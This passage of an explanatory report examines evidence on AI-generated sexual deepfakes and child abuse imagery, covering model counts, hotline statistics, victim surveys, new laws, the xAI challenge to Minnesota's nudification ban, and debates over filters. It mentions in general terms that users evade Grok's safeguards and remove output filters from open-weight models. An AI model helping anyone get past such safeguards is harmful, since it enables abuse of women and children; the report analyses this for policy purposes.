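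Keyword searches can also overstate the number of abusive models. Kamachee and colleagues found more than 26,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face in January 2026 by searching for words that abusers often use as code. The words also have ordinary meanings, and the team warns that a match is not a clear sign of an abusive model.

Downloads are an equally loose measure of harm, since one person may download a model and never open it while another makes thousands of pictures with it. Hugging Face shows downloads for the past month and Civitai shows them for a model's lifetime, so the two hosts' figures can't be compared directly. Some users never download a model because a commercial service runs it for them. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the models they studied on two such services, neither of which publishes how often people use them.

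The largest gap in these counts is models that nobody publishes. Civitai reported that people trained 446,000 LoRAs with its tools in 2024. In January 2025, Wagner and Cetinic found 221,304 add-on files of all kinds on the site, including those from earlier years and those trained elsewhere. At least half of the LoRAs from 2024 therefore never became separate public entries. Many were probably failed attempts or new versions of an existing model, but some must have been for private use.

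Kamachee and colleagues looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat servers but could count models or videos on only eight of them (the six Reddit forums, Civitai and the archive). They cite Graphika, which found 52 Telegram groups that gave access to services for making synthetic NCII, with at least a million users in total. They also cite the security company ActiveFence, which estimated that discussion threads about making such images of private individuals increased by 400% between 2022 and 2023. That estimate covers threads rather than images, and without a starting number it doesn't show how large the problem is.

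Public counts are most likely to miss victims who are not public figures. The hand-labelled study left out Civitai models with fewer than 250 downloads, and the study that identified 8,243 people relied on a language model to recognise them. A teenager who trains a LoRA on a classmate's photographs has no reason to upload it for strangers, and if he shares the pictures only with a few friends, neither the model nor the pictures will appear in these figures.

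## Hotline reports and surveys of people harmed

Counts of public models miss some victims, who may still contact a hotline or describe the abuse in a survey. Hotlines record what companies and the public send them, so their figures depend on who looks for abuse and who reports it. Surveys can also include victims who never reported the abuse, as long as they know the pictures exist.

### Reports to the CyberTipline

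The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the national system for reporting online child sexual exploitation. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* puts the number of reports linked to generative AI at 4,700 for 2023 and 67,000 for 2024. Kamachee and colleagues point out that these include reports about guides to grooming children, for example, as well as pictures.

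Most of the increase came in the second half of 2024. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) gives 6,835 reports for the first half of that year, which leaves about 60,000 for the second. A few large companies starting to search their systems and report what they found would explain the jump better than a rise in abuse would. Abuse is unlikely to have grown ninefold in six months, almost two years after Stable Diffusion's release.

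NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, published in March 2026, put the 2025 total of AI-related reports at more than 1.5 million, but 1.1 million of these came from Amazon AI Services and contained no information that anyone could act on. NCMEC has since changed the total on its website to "more than 400,000". It had earlier announced 440,419 for the first six months alone, so that figure almost certainly included reports that the new total leaves out, probably Amazon's.

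| Type of report, 2025 | Number (at least) |
|---|---|
| Users altering CSAM files with AI, or otherwise using AI on them, without a written prompt | 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a written prompt | 30,000 |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000 |
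| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | 200,000 |

The 7,000 reports of people generating or possessing AI-made CSAM are less than 2% of even the reduced total. Half of the reports include no explanation of how anyone used AI.

NCMEC's staff also classify the files themselves, and from 2023 to 2025 they labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that submitted files labelled just over 11,000, although the reporting form has had an option for this since October 2023. Companies evidently miss or don't bother to mark most of the AI material they report. AI material is still a small part of what the CyberTipline receives, which was 61.8 million files in 2025 alone.

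These figures do not measure the number of children affected. The closest figure comes from NCMEC, which knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM who were identified in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

NCMEC's annual figures end with 2025. Childlight, a child safety research institute, was still citing that year's total of more than 400,000 AI-linked reports in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026).

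### How 13 videos became a 26,362% rise

The best-known statistic about AI-made abuse videos comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline that helped LAION clean its collection. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reports that analysts found 3,440 such videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024:

$$\frac{3{,}440-13}{13}\times 100\% \approx 26{,}362\%$$

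Because the starting number is so small, a few more videos can change the percentage a lot. If analysts had found another 13 videos in 2024, the rise would have been about 13,100%. The final count for 2025 was 3,443, three more than the earlier count, so IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives the rise as 26,385%.

The growth from almost none to more than 3,000 in a year is real, and it is alarming even without the percentage. But other IWF counts for the same two years show much smaller percentage increases. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports, each of which can cover many files. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts images and videos together and finds an increase of 14%.

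| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI images and videos together | about 7,040 (calculated) | 8,029 | +14% |
| AI still images | about 7,030 (calculated) | 4,586 (calculated) | −35% |

If these counts are comparable, still images fell by about a third while videos rose sharply. The hotline counts only what its staff find and assess, so offenders may have switched to video, or analysts may have spent more of their time on it.

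The number of still images then rose sharply. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. (The 4,512 is slightly below the 4,586 that subtraction gives, and the reason is unclear.) At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 12,600, also well above the 2024 total. Some of the images showed children under two (IWF, 2026). The half-year figures exclude videos, so they don't show whether the number of videos kept growing.

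AI material remains a small part of what the hotline handles. In 2025 its analysts confirmed CSAM in 312,030 reports, and the 491 with realistic AI material would be about one in 640 of these. But analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of the non-AI videos.

The true number of AI images is probably higher. The IWF says its analysts often recognise a picture as synthetic only because they already know the victim it depicts. If a realistic fake shows a child who has never appeared in abuse material before, analysts may count it as a photograph.

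### Children who report pictures of themselves

The IWF and the counselling service Childline also run Report Remove, where people under 18 in the UK can ask for help with nude or sexual pictures of themselves. Since 2025 the form has let them say whether they believe a picture is fake. According to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), 397 reports in 2025 and 420 in the first six months of 2026 included at least one suspected fake. Analysts judged that the pictures met the legal definition of CSAM in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 ones.

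These reports come from the people in the pictures, so they are better evidence about victims than a count of files. They don't establish that AI was involved, because the form relies on what the child believes and also covers ordinary photo editing. The option was also new in 2025, so part of the increase could come from more children noticing it.

### What teenagers have heard, seen and experienced

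The most quoted American survey comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit in Washington. It asked about the 2023–24 school year, and 15% of public high school students said they had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone at their school (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024). K-12 Dive estimates that this equals 2.3 million students nationally. The survey covered 1,316 students, 1,006 teachers and 1,028 parents (CDT, 2024), and the student sample gives a margin of error of about two percentage points.

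The 2.3 million figure counts students who had heard of an incident, so the number of victims could be far smaller. In a school of 1,000, the rate would be 15% if 150 students heard about a single fake nude. Common Sense Media (2026) cites a later CDT figure of 12%. The difference between 15% and 12% is too small to prove a decline, especially as the number of such tools has grown.

In a UK survey, 13% of teenagers had "experienced" nude deepfakes, according to *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools*. This figure may include teenagers who were not depicted themselves, since someone who was sent a fake nude of a classmate has arguably experienced one too. The same article mentions a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, in which one in ten of the minors knew of friends or classmates who had made such images of other children. In a Spanish study, one in five young people said somebody had used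 AI to make nude images of them before they turned 18. Few of them regarded this as abusive or illegal, so a questionnaire limited to "abuse" could miss them.

One recent survey found much higher rates than the rest. Of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 surveyed online for *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026), 55.3% said they had created at least one image with a nudification tool, and 36.3% said somebody had made such an image of them without their consent.

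The first figure includes consensual images, so it isn't a rate of abuse. The second, the 36% who said they were victims, is more than double the 15% in CDT's survey who had only heard of a victim. A sample of 557 gives a margin of error of about four points, so chance can't explain the gap. Nudification apps did become easier to find in the two years between the surveys, but teenagers may also have understood the questions more broadly than intended or answered them as a joke. Until somebody repeats the result with another sample, it is safer to treat it as an outlier.

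### Adults, and who is targeted

Among adults the reported rate is much lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2%, or about 350 people, said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) cites a survey of 16,000 people in which 22.6% had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse, which also includes sharing real nudes, secret filming and threats. These figures suggest that fakes affect about a tenth as many people as image-based abuse in general, although the surveys may already be out of date because the technology changes so fast.

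In most of the evidence about the pictures themselves, the people shown are women and girls. Girls made up 97% of the illegal AI images that the IWF assessed in 2025, and 98% of those from the first half of 2026 for which analysts recorded age and sex. Children who looked 7 to 10 years old were the largest age group in 2025, at 44% of images. However, the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that some creators make large sets of the same child, so these are percentages of images rather than of children, and one child can account for hundreds of images.

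Surveys of victims are less one-sided than hotline reports. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) cites earlier research in which men, younger people, people with disabilities and sexual minorities were more likely than others to report digitally altered intimate images of themselves. Surveys and hotlines measure different things, which may explain why the result for men seems to contradict the hotline data. A few women can appear in thousands of pictures on public sites, whereas a man blackmailed with one fake counts as one victim in a survey. Women may also be less likely to know about their pictures if these circulate among strangers. These explanations are plausible but untested, and there is still little research on the creation of fakes, as opposed to the sharing of real pictures.

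### People who make the images

In a survey reported by Education Week (2025), more than 30% of the young people who admitted making deepfake nudes had made images of minors. More than half had shared images with friends or people at their school, and 27% said they had kept them to themselves. This subgroup is small, so the percentages may be based on very few people. But if about a quarter of creators show the images to nobody, many victims will never learn about them, and hotlines and victim surveys can't count those victims.

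Interviews give a better idea of motives and methods. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, researchers interviewed victims and ten perpetrators. All ten perpetrators had made and shared images, most often sending them by private message to the victim, the victim's friends or family, or their own friends. One man posted fakes of his former partner in a WhatsApp group and considered putting them on pornography sites to damage her career. Because the perpetrators were only ten volunteers, the interviews can't be used to estimate how common this behavior is.

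Others learn from strangers. The University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026) covers 282,154 posts on an anonymous message board and 78,308 on Reddit, from June to November 2025. The researchers developed categories from 200 random posts on each site, then applied them to the full collection. They identified "educators" who answered beginners' questions and followed up afterwards, and 56.3% of these educators helped less experienced users become more advanced. Technically skilled people preferred the anonymous board. Many users knew they were breaking the law but didn't seem worried about it.

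The Stop It Now helpline, which British people can call about their own behaviour, told the IWF that the number of callers who had used AI to view or create sexual images of children doubled in a year. Of those who had accessed AI images, 91% had also seen sexual images of real children that weren't made with AI. This doesn't show that the AI images led them to the others, since they may have seen the others first. People who call a helpline may also differ from those who don't.

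### Harm to victims

Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC, quoted by the IWF, says children who contact Childline about such pictures are often frightened, ashamed and unsure where to turn. Offenders can blackmail even children who refuse to send nude pictures. In cases NCMEC has seen, the offender generated a nude picture of the child instead, then used it to demand real ones.

Victims at school often have to keep seeing the people responsible. Common Sense Media describes an American case in which girls felt humiliated because they still had to attend classes with the boys who had made fake nudes of them. The school suspended only one of the boys. In Louisiana, a middle school expelled a girl who had started a fight with a boy she accused of making such images of her and her friends. Both accounts are brief and second-hand, but in each the school's response added to the harm.

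Adults can face similar problems at work. In CDT's survey, 43% of the teachers who knew of sexual deepfakes at their school said the deepfakes involved staff, according to K-12 Dive. A teacher shown in one has to face a class that may have seen it. The man who thought of ruining his former partner's career evidently expected employers or colleagues to react to a fake much as they would to a real photograph.

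*Traces of Abuse* reports that partners and former partners are the most common perpetrators of image-based sexual abuse in general, and that victims often become mistrustful of strangers and change how they behave online. Kevin Butler, who led the Florida study, told the University of Florida that an abuser can use real or fake pictures to stop a partner from leaving, reporting violence or seeking custody of children. The threat of publication works because the victim expects it to damage their reputation, so the abuser may never need to publish anything.

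It is less clear whether fakes cause different harms from real pictures. Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *There is nothing fake about the harm*, note that few studies had examined this. Someone whose face appears on an invented body can at least truthfully say the picture is fake, but that only helps if others believe it.

### Tracing a picture to a model

Hotline records seldom identify the model used to make an image. NCMEC's published categories describe what users did with AI but don't name the software they used. A victim who receives a fake nude usually can't tell whether it was made with Stable Diffusion, a newer model or an app whose developer doesn't disclose the model.

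CyberTipline figures are also likely to overrepresent hosted services and to miss much of what people do with downloaded models such as Stable Diffusion. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can detect and report even a failed attempt. When someone runs a model at home, a report is possible only after the picture reaches a platform or another person.

Some evidence points to Stable Diffusion and its descendants. Kamachee and colleagues name Stable Diffusion and Flux as the main image models behind the spread of realistic sexual deepfakes, and conclude that derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.x became effective tools for making NCII. They rely on research into shared models and online communities, which doesn't link particular victims' pictures to particular models. The IWF reports that offenders can use LoRAs to make realistic deepfakes of specific children. This suggests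 the use of models that people can retrain, including Stable Diffusion and many others.

Estimating how many pictures an output filter would have prevented requires knowing how many came from a given model, how many of those were made through a service instead of at home, and how often the filter works. In an invented example, a hotline receives 1,000 fake nudes. Descendants of Stable Diffusion produced 400 of them, and 100 of those 400 came from services without a filter. A filter that catches 80% would have stopped 80 pictures, or fewer if some users had moved elsewhere. If 700 had come from descendants of Stable Diffusion, 600 of them through services without a filter, it would have stopped up to 480. The figures that NCMEC and the IWF publish don't show which scenario is closer to the truth.

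## Laws and court cases

A law against posting fake nudes can be enforced even if nobody knows which model generated them, because prosecutors only have to show who posted them. Laws about the tools are newer, and what they cover depends on their wording. A ban on nudification apps, for instance, may not cover a downloadable model that can do the same thing.

The main laws bind people who share images, platforms that display them, people who make them, suppliers of tools, and developers:

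| Law | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal part (US) | People who publish intimate images without consent | 2 years in prison, or 3 if the victim is a minor | Yes, since May 2025 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty (US) | Platforms | $53,088 per violation | Yes, since 19 May 2026 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (England and Wales) | People who make or request fake intimate images of adults | Prison or a fine, in a magistrates' court | Yes, since February 2026 |
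| Crime and Policing legislation (UK) | Makers and suppliers of CSAM generators and nudification tools | 5 years in prison for CSAM generators | Uncertain |
| Amendment to the AI Act (EU) | Suppliers and users of nudification systems | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Reportedly from December 2026 |
| Chapter 72 of 2026 (Minnesota) | Owners of websites, apps and software | $500,000 per access, download or use | On hold since 2 October 2026 |
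| Act 827 of 2025 (Arkansas) | Developers | Damages in a civil suit | Yes, since 2025 |

### Sharing: the TAKE IT DOWN Act

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), it makes publishing intimate images without consent a federal crime in certain circumstances. This part took effect immediately. It covers "digital forgeries", the Act's term for deepfakes, if a reasonable viewer could not tell them from real pictures. RedState (2026) reported that the maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish such a picture, real or fake, is also a crime.

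The Act doesn't punish anyone for making a fake nude of an adult and keeping it, or for supplying the model.

Its second part applies to "covered platforms". In a letter to website operators, the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, described these as platforms that serve the public and either mainly provide a forum for content from users or regularly publish, host or make available NCII. A covered platform must give people a way to request removal and take down the picture and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. A platform that ignored 100 valid requests could owe up to $5.3 million. But the victim has to find the picture first. A cropped version may also need another request because it is not an identical copy.

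Civitai displays millions of pictures from its users and would probably count as a forum. Hugging Face is a less clear case because it is mainly a library of models and code. The duty covers only intimate pictures, and a LoRA trained on someone's face is a file of numbers. The person could therefore have nude sample images removed but could not use this Act to make the host delete the model.

### Twelve warning letters and a first conviction

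The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026, and the FTC (2026) opened a website where people can report platforms that don't comply. It also warned 12 nudification websites in letters dated 20 May, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The FTC told the operators that its staff had reason to believe their sites were covered platforms and had no proper way to request removal. The letters were not a formal finding, but the FTC asked the operators to contact it within 48 hours.

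A typical nudification site sends the picture to one customer and might not show it to anyone else. The FTC probably has to argue that generating a picture for a customer counts as making it available in order to treat such a site as a covered platform, and no court seems to have decided that question. Even if the FTC is right, a site could comply by adding a removal form and keep selling fake nudes. The FTC could still pursue the business under its general power over unfair practices, which the letters also mention.

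In September, the FTC was still explaining how to report a platform that ignores a removal request (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It does not appear to have sued anyone for violating the removal duty by early December.

Prosecutors have used the criminal part of the Take It Down Act. The Washington Times (2026) reported that James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. The local US attorney believed it was the first conviction under the Act. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported that Strahler later received 15 years in prison. Investigators had found more than 3,000 real and AI-generated abuse images on his devices, and he had threatened many victims with violence.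 The sentence covers all of these crimes together, so it is a poor guide to what someone would get for posting a single deepfake, for which the maximum is two or three years.

### Making the image: the offence in England and Wales

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime in England and Wales to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult, or ask someone else to create one, without the person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The government brought the offence into force in February 2026, soon after people began using Grok to undress women in photos. Making such pictures of children was already illegal.

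The offence applies to anyone who makes or requests a fake nude image, whether they use a nudification app or run Stable Diffusion at home, even if they never share it. It therefore covers private use, which website filters cannot prevent, but it is hard to enforce in those cases. If a man makes a fake nude of a colleague and shows it to nobody, the police will probably learn of it only if they search his computer for another reason. Developers and hosts are not the main targets of the offence.

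### Supplying the tool: the UK, the EU and Minnesota

The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained an offence aimed at software for making CSAM. Making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything "made or adapted" for creating such images would be punishable by up to five years in prison. The word "adapted" fits a LoRA or other model fine-tuned for this purpose. The wording would be very hard to apply to a general model like Stable Diffusion 1.5, even though its training data included CSAM, because its developers did not make it for that purpose.

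In December 2025, the government also promised to create an offence covering nudification tools, and it later chose the same bill to do so. Ministers said the offence would target tools designed to make intimate images without consent. Because this again depends on a tool's purpose, the offence would apply more clearly to an app that advertises undressing people than to an image editor that can also do it. Offences like these have no effect until ministers bring them into force, and it is uncertain whether they had done so by December 2026.

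European Union negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to a package of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, that includes a ban on nudification apps from December 2026, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions. The European Parliament had asked for a ban on systems that make sexually explicit or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with an exception for systems that have effective safety measures. If the final rules work this way, an ordinary image editor might be illegal unless it has a good filter.

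The AI Act distinguishes between a model and a system, which is a model with further parts added, such as an interface. A nudification website and a Hugging Face Space are clearly systems, but a file of weights alone may not be. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems, but the exemption doesn't cover prohibited practices, so giving away a nudification program would not make it legal.

Minnesota's law, *Chapter 72*, goes further. Anyone who owns or controls a "website, application, software, program, or other service" must not let users "access, download, or use" it to nudify a picture, or nudify one for them. To nudify means to add an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe it is the pictured person's. The law also bans advertising such a service.

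The state can seek penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the money goes to groups that help crime victims. People shown in the pictures can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages.

The law's words "software" and "download" could cover a model that people run at home. But the law exempts anything that requires a user's "technical skill", which it defines as substantial skill and judgment in directing the output. Installing a model can be difficult, but it isn't obviously part of directing the output. With Stable Diffusion in 2022, users had to mark the region to change, try different prompts and repair the result, which might count as technical skill. The image editors that Bouchaud and Semenzin tested in 2026 needed only one plain sentence, which seems to take little skill. The same law might exempt an old open-weight model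 and cover a new one.

It is also unclear who "controls" a model after release. A developer no longer controls the copies that people have downloaded, though it may still own the copyright and offer the file. A host like Hugging Face clearly controls its website, but the law leaves intact Section 230, the federal rule that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. Hugging Face would probably rely on that rule for models its users upload. Its position would be weaker for a Space that generates the picture on Hugging Face's own computers.

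The next table gives the most likely reading of each law's wording. Courts have yet to confirm most of it.

| Law | General open-weight model | Model fine-tuned for abuse | Host | App or website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US removal duty | No | No | Only for pictures it displays | Yes, in the FTC's view |
| UK offence on CSAM generators | No | Yes | Probably, if it knows what the file is | Yes, if made or adapted for CSAM |
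| UK offence on nudification tools | Probably not | Probably | Possibly | Yes |
| EU ban | Probably not as a bare file | Only clearly as part of a working system | Unclear | Yes |
| Minnesota's law | Unclear | Probably | Possibly, unless Section 230 protects it | Yes |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Yes, if it lacked reasonable safeguards | Possibly | Unclear | Possibly |

### What "reasonable safeguards" could mean in Arkansas

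Arkansas Act 827 of 2025 allows a suit where "reasonable safeguards" were missing. Of the laws in the table, it is the most directly relevant to a company that publishes a general model, because its test is what the developer did to prevent abuse rather than whether abuse was the model's purpose. No court appears to have interpreted "reasonable safeguards" yet.

A court would probably expect a hosted service to use filters and suspend users who keep trying to undress people in images. For a downloadable model, a victim's lawyer could argue that an optional safety checker was never a reasonable safeguard and that the developer should have built some protection into the weights. That might mean filtering the training data or erasing concepts from the model, and testing whether the protection survives fine-tuning.

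The developer could answer that enough retraining can defeat any of these. To weigh such arguments, American courts sometimes use a formula that the judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 in a case about a runaway barge. Applied to a safeguard, it says that leaving the safeguard out is careless if

$$B<nL$$

where $B$ is its cost, $n$ is the number of abusive images it could be expected to prevent, and $L$ is the average harm from each.

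Suppose, using invented numbers, that filtering the training data costs $300,000 and would prevent 50 images, and that a court values the harm at $20,000 per image. Filtering would prevent $1 million of harm, so the developer should have filtered. But if most abusers would download a retrained version instead, the filter might prevent only five images, or $100,000 of harm, and leaving it out would be reasonable by this test. Putting a price on such harm is crude, and a court might well refuse to do it. Still, the example shows why experiments on how long erasure lasts could become evidence in court.

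A judge or jury might also compare the developer with its competitors. Because Black Forest Labs took precautions with FLUX.2, another company would have trouble claiming that nothing could be done. But most of the video developers that Kamachee and colleagues reviewed described no technical precautions, and a defendant could point to that as normal practice.

The victim would probably also have to show that the picture came from the defendant's model, which is seldom possible when someone made it at home. If a third party had fine-tuned the model, the developer could blame them. The law may also not cover Stable Diffusion's 2022 versions, because Stability AI released them three years before Arkansas passed it, and courts don't usually apply new duties to past conduct.

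### xAI's challenge to the Minnesota law

Minnesota's lawmakers approved the nudification ban by 197 votes to 1, and the governor signed it on 7 May 2026. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. Fortune (2026) described the lawsuit as a possible test of how far states can go in regulating AI.

xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because it covers far too many pictures. In a filing quoted by Masnick and Moody (2026), in *Nudification stories*, the company lists what the law leaves out. It has no requirement that the person didn't consent, that the company knew what was happening, or that anyone shared the picture. It has no protection for companies that police misuse and no exception for art, medicine, politics or religion. xAI also calculated that a company whose users generated 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion, according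 to TechSpot. That is the maximum penalty multiplied by 100,000, and a court could impose much less.

The law uses the definition of intimate parts in Minnesota's criminal code, which includes the inner thigh. The legal commentator Kathryn Tewson pointed out that if she uploaded a picture of herself in a sundress and asked Grok to put her in a bikini, Grok would break the law by complying. Masnick thinks legislators had a clear model for a better law in the state's ban on sharing real intimate images. Minnesota's highest court upheld that ban in 2020 because it required intent and a lack of consent, and had exceptions for things like journalism.

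In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that the law regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone says. It compares the feature to software for breaking copy protection, which courts have allowed the government to restrict. If a court accepts this argument, the law only has to avoid burdening much more speech than necessary. If the court decides that the law targets pictures because of their content, the state has the much harder task of proving that no less restrictive law would work as well.

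The state's argument is not very convincing, because deciding whether Grok has broken the law requires looking at what the picture shows. The state answers that a rule can require looking at the content and still be neutral about the ideas expressed.

The state argues that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, so the law blocks only one way of making a consensual picture. This argument works for an ordinary nude but not for a picture of Tewson in a bikini she may not own. The state also argues that a swimmer who chose to appear in a swimsuit is different from a clothed person whom software puts into one. That difference is a good reason to ban such pictures when they are made without consent, but this law applies even when the person consents.

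The state's two replies on satire are hard to reconcile. It says parody is exempt because the law covers only pictures that a reasonable person would believe. It also says that someone who wants a shirtless picture of a politician can make it in Photoshop, without an automatic tool. Satirists would not need Photoshop if the exemption covered such pictures.

Minnesota has a stronger argument about the scale of the abuse. xAI is challenging the whole law before the state has enforced it, so it has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The state notes that xAI itself disclosed 70,000 reports to NCMEC, 50,000 suspended accounts and 244 arrests in 2026, but gave no figures for lawful pictures that the law would block. The state also argues that existing laws act too late, because the harm occurs when the software makes the picture and a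 law about sharing can't prevent that. Three women told a legislative committee that a man they had trusted used their photographs, and those of dozens of others, to make such images.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's AI nudification ban on 31 July and again on 4 September. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes the second ruling. Frank found that xAI's wait of almost three months "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm". A company must normally show such harm to have a law suspended during a case. He also found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". He did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

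Masnick objected that three months is an ordinary time to prepare such a case, and that the main precedent Frank cited involved voters who had waited six years. The state had a more recent comparison in another Minnesota law, a ban on prediction markets due to take effect on the same day. Opponents of that law had sued by early June, early enough for a ruling in July. This shows that xAI could have sued sooner, but not that the company would suffer no harm.

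xAI appealed, and on 2 October the federal appeals court put the law on hold while the appeal continues, as reported in Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts usually consider who is likely to win before they issue such an order, so it is a mildly good sign for xAI, but it doesn't show which of the company's arguments the judges found persuasive. xAI sued only the attorney general. Whether victims can still bring their own suits under the law in the meantime is therefore less certain than the headlines suggest.

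The law had an effect before the pause. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had changed in Minnesota by the time Frank ruled in September. According to the state's memorandum, xAI admitted that it could disable the feature selectively.

### Lawsuits over Grok and the referral of Hugging Face

Victims have also sued xAI without relying on a law specifically against nudification tools. The state's memorandum lists a class action in California by five children, who allege that people used their photographs to make CSAM with Grok. Two families in Arkansas filed cases in July 2026 with similar allegations about their daughters. These cases could become an early test of "reasonable safeguards" if the families rely on Act 827. A British member of parliament has also sued over sexualised fakes of her. SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion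 dollars for possible losses from these and other claims.

In January 2026, two regulators used their existing powers over platforms to open investigations into X. Ofcom, the British regulator, acted under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Both investigations concern the network where the pictures appeared, so they are of little help with an image model that has no social network attached.

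xAI, for its part, has begun suing users who it says evaded Grok's safeguards to make sexual images of people without consent. It can do this because Grok's users have accounts. Stability AI would have no comparable list of people who run Stable Diffusion at home.

The action against Hugging Face is at a much earlier stage. Loupia reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and the police service Pharos, which takes reports of illegal online content, after AI Forensics published its tests in July 2026. A referral only asks an authority to look into a matter, and no penalty appears to have followed.

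Under the Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for users' illegal material until it knows about it, and no one can require the host to monitor everything. In the summer of 2026 it was debatable whether a Space (an app hosted on Hugging Face) that can undress people was itself illegal material. The EU's new ban should make it easier to show that it is. If such a Space is a prohibited system, a complaint would make Hugging Face aware of it and therefore responsible for acting.

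### Operators who are anonymous or abroad

In the best-known case against nudification websites, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024 under California's law against unfair business practices. The sites had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year, a figure the Minnesota Attorney General's Office later repeated when defending the nudification ban. The defendants included companies in the United States, Britain and Estonia, and people the city could identify only by placeholder names.

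By mid-2025, according to Chiu's office, ten of the sites had gone offline or were no longer accessible in California. One American company had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop running such sites. Some operators may be blocking only visitors from California while still serving everyone else, and a closed site can reappear under a reseller's name.

The other cases follow the same pattern. Strahler lived in Ohio, where federal agents could search his devices. xAI has offices, lawyers and a product it wants to sell in Minnesota. By contrast, the FTC's only known action against nudification sites has been to send letters asking the operators to reply. Minnesota's law lets victims who live in the state sue in its courts, wherever the operator is, but a victim who wins against an unnamed operator abroad still has to find the operator and collect the money. According to testimony the state cites,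 more than half of victims don't know who made the pictures.

Prosecutors and regulators can achieve more by approaching the companies that these services depend on. Minnesota's ban on advertising nudification services would apply to a promoter in Minneapolis even if the website's owner were on another continent. Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, without a court order.

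## Arguments for and against requiring filters

A law or a host's rules could require companies that run image generators for the public to check prompts and finished pictures, or could require developers to build protection into a model before releasing its weights. Most objections to filters are much stronger against one of these requirements than the other.

### Filters that users can remove

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out its output filter, and people who want abusive pictures have a strong motive to do so. A rule requiring the filter would therefore inconvenience honest users without stopping the people who want to make such pictures.

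Even supporters of stricter safeguards accept that users can easily disable filters outside the weights. Kamachee and colleagues call such filters empirically weak for this reason. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) agree that these guardrails are easy to get around in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a position paper on the benefits and risks of releasing weights.

The second half is more doubtful, because not everyone who makes a fake nude is skilled or determined. Edan Kauer, writing for the free-speech group FIRE, describes a Texas case that helped inspire the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A boy used AI to make fake nudes of a 14-year-old classmate and seven other girls from their social media photos, then shared them on Snapchat. People like him might give up if the first few apps blocked their requests, though nobody has measured how many would.

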